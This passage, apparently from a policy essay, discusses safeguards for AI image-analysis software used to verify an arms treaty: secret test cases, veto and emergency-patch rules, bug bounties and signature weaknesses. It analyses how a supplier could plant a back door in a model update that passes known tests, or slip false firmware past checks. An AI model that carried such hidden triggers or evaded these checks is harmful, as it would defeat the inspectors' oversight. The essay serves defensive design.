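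After installing the update, the states could run the old version beside the new one for a month and have people examine any image for which the two give different results. Alves and colleagues use a similar idea in their commercial service, where each answer is provisional for a fixed period. Anyone can pay for a light audit, in which a few randomly chosen machines repeat the calculation, or make a formal challenge, which a larger committee decides by a two-thirds vote. An operator that gave a false answer loses money it had deposited.

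The provisional period would suit a treaty, but the vote would not, because it relies on at least two-thirds of the voting power being honest. An agreement between two states has only two voters, and either may be dishonest.

### Test cases that the rival has never seen

A supplier who knows all 10,000 stored cases can design a malicious update to behave well on all of them. Each state should therefore keep some cases secret, perhaps 2,000. If both have the weights and the software, each can run its secret cases at home and say nothing unless it finds a problem.

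It would then have to show the case that failed, which makes false alarms possible. Software that nobody has tampered with can still fail on certain pictures, as Chen and colleagues found with compiled models. A state that wanted to block an untampered update could look for such a picture after receiving the new code and claim to have chosen it beforehand. To prevent this, the states could exchange hashes of their secret cases before either sees the update. They would add a random number to each picture before hashing it, so that nobody could identify the picture by hashing commercial images. A state that revealed one failed case could not use it again, but its other 1,999 cases would stay secret.

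A state might also find a suspicious picture later by studying the new code. That would still deserve an investigation, but it wouldn't be evidence of how the update behaves on ordinary images.

Secret cases are harder to use if the model exists only in a shared data centre, because each state would have to bring its pictures there. Harack and colleagues observe that a state checking a rival's AI has to protect its test data, just as the rival protects the data it feeds to the system. They would keep the checking machines separate where necessary, which would add some delay. Even if the cases stay secret, they are unlikely to reveal a rare trigger.

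### Who gains from delay or a false alarm

| Rule | Who gains from delay | Who gains from a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual veto: both states must approve an update | A state that wants concessions on some other matter | The same state, since an alleged back door is a respectable reason to refuse |
| The old version runs until both approve the new one | A state that can exploit a flaw in the old version | The same state, if it can discredit the repair |
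| Either state may install a temporary emergency patch | Nobody, since the patch takes effect at once | A state that wants to get its own code into the system |
| The model stops running during a dispute | A state with something to hide | The same state, since its complaint switches off the inspections |

A mutual veto is probably unavoidable, because neither government would let its rival change the model alone. But a veto doesn't determine what happens while the two states disagree, so they also need one of the other rules.

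If the states disagree about an update, the best default is to keep running the old version. Both have tested it, and refusing an update leaves the system as it is. However, a state might veto the repair of a flaw it was exploiting. It would help to set a deadline for written objections and to count a demonstrated flaw in favour of the repair. Until the states agreed, people could examine every image from sites where the flaw might matter.

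The states shouldn't treat silence as consent to an update, because a supplier could send so many that its rival couldn't read them all.

Emergency patches need tighter limits. The agreement could let a patch run for 14 days and then restore the old version automatically unless both states had approved the change. At 5,000 images a week, the patched model would process 10,000 images in that time. The states could save them all and run them through the approved version later. This would probably reveal a planted change, though perhaps only after the trucks had gone. The unpatched version should therefore run at the same time on a separate machine, and an alert from either version should count. The patch could then create false alerts but not suppress real ones. The unpatched machine would still have the flaw, so the states would have to isolate it and wipe it after each image.

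Stopping the model is the most dangerous rule, since it rewards the state that is cheating. An agreement could remove the reward by replacing the model with something more intrusive while it is stopped. If each state could make an extra on-site visit for every day without the model, a government with missiles to hide would have little reason to stop it. An honest government that suspected a back door could still stop the model and would lose only some privacy.

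### Open development and rewards for finding flaws

Bucknall and colleagues propose developing verification software in the open. The two states would sacrifice little secrecy by doing so, because both would already have the code. It would mainly let people in other countries read the code too. The states could encourage them to look for flaws by offering a bug bounty, a payment to anyone who reports one.

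A flaw that hides an arsenal would be worth more to a government than any bounty. Bounties still attract people who wouldn't sell to a government and people who want the credit. The states could also spend some of the money on their own searches for flaws before each update, since Lebar's experience suggests that AI has made such searches cheap.

The reports would have to reach both states at the same time. A joint office could receive them, but national law may conflict with this. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within two days. The agreement would have to exempt treaty software from such rules or ensure that the other state is told just as quickly. It could also limit payment to reports that include a file or program demonstrating the flaw, which would discourage invented reports.

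If the states review the same code separately, the overlap between their findings can suggest how many flaws remain. Suppose Washington finds 20 flaws and Beijing finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Beijing has then found half of the flaws that Washington found. If it has also found half of all the flaws in the code, its 15 imply a total of 30. The two states have found 25 between them, so about five would remain.

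The true number is probably higher than the estimate, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. The estimate would also be too low if a state kept its most useful discoveries to itself.

### When signatures become weaker

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

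If one of those algorithms protects software updates, someone who knew the method might be able to sign a malicious driver in Nvidia's name. The announcement does not show that anyone can do this today, but it is still a reason not to freeze everything, because a signature algorithm can become unsafe even if the software that uses it never changes.

Washington may know which algorithms are weak, and Beijing can't be sure that American advice on replacing them is complete. The two states could avoid relying on each other's judgement by requiring both governments to sign every update, each with an algorithm of its own choosing, so that a forger would have to break both algorithms.

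They could also rely less on signatures. If both states have built the same image library from source, each can compare the installed file with its own copy byte by byte, regardless of who signed it. For files too large to compare this way often, they could compare hashes from two functions of different design, such as SHA-256 and SHA-3.

Firmware is a harder problem because an Nvidia chip checks for Nvidia's signature, not the two governments', and chips often store the means of checking in circuits that can't be changed. If that signature method failed, the state with physical access to the machines might be able to load false firmware directly, and the only reliable repair might be to replace the chips.
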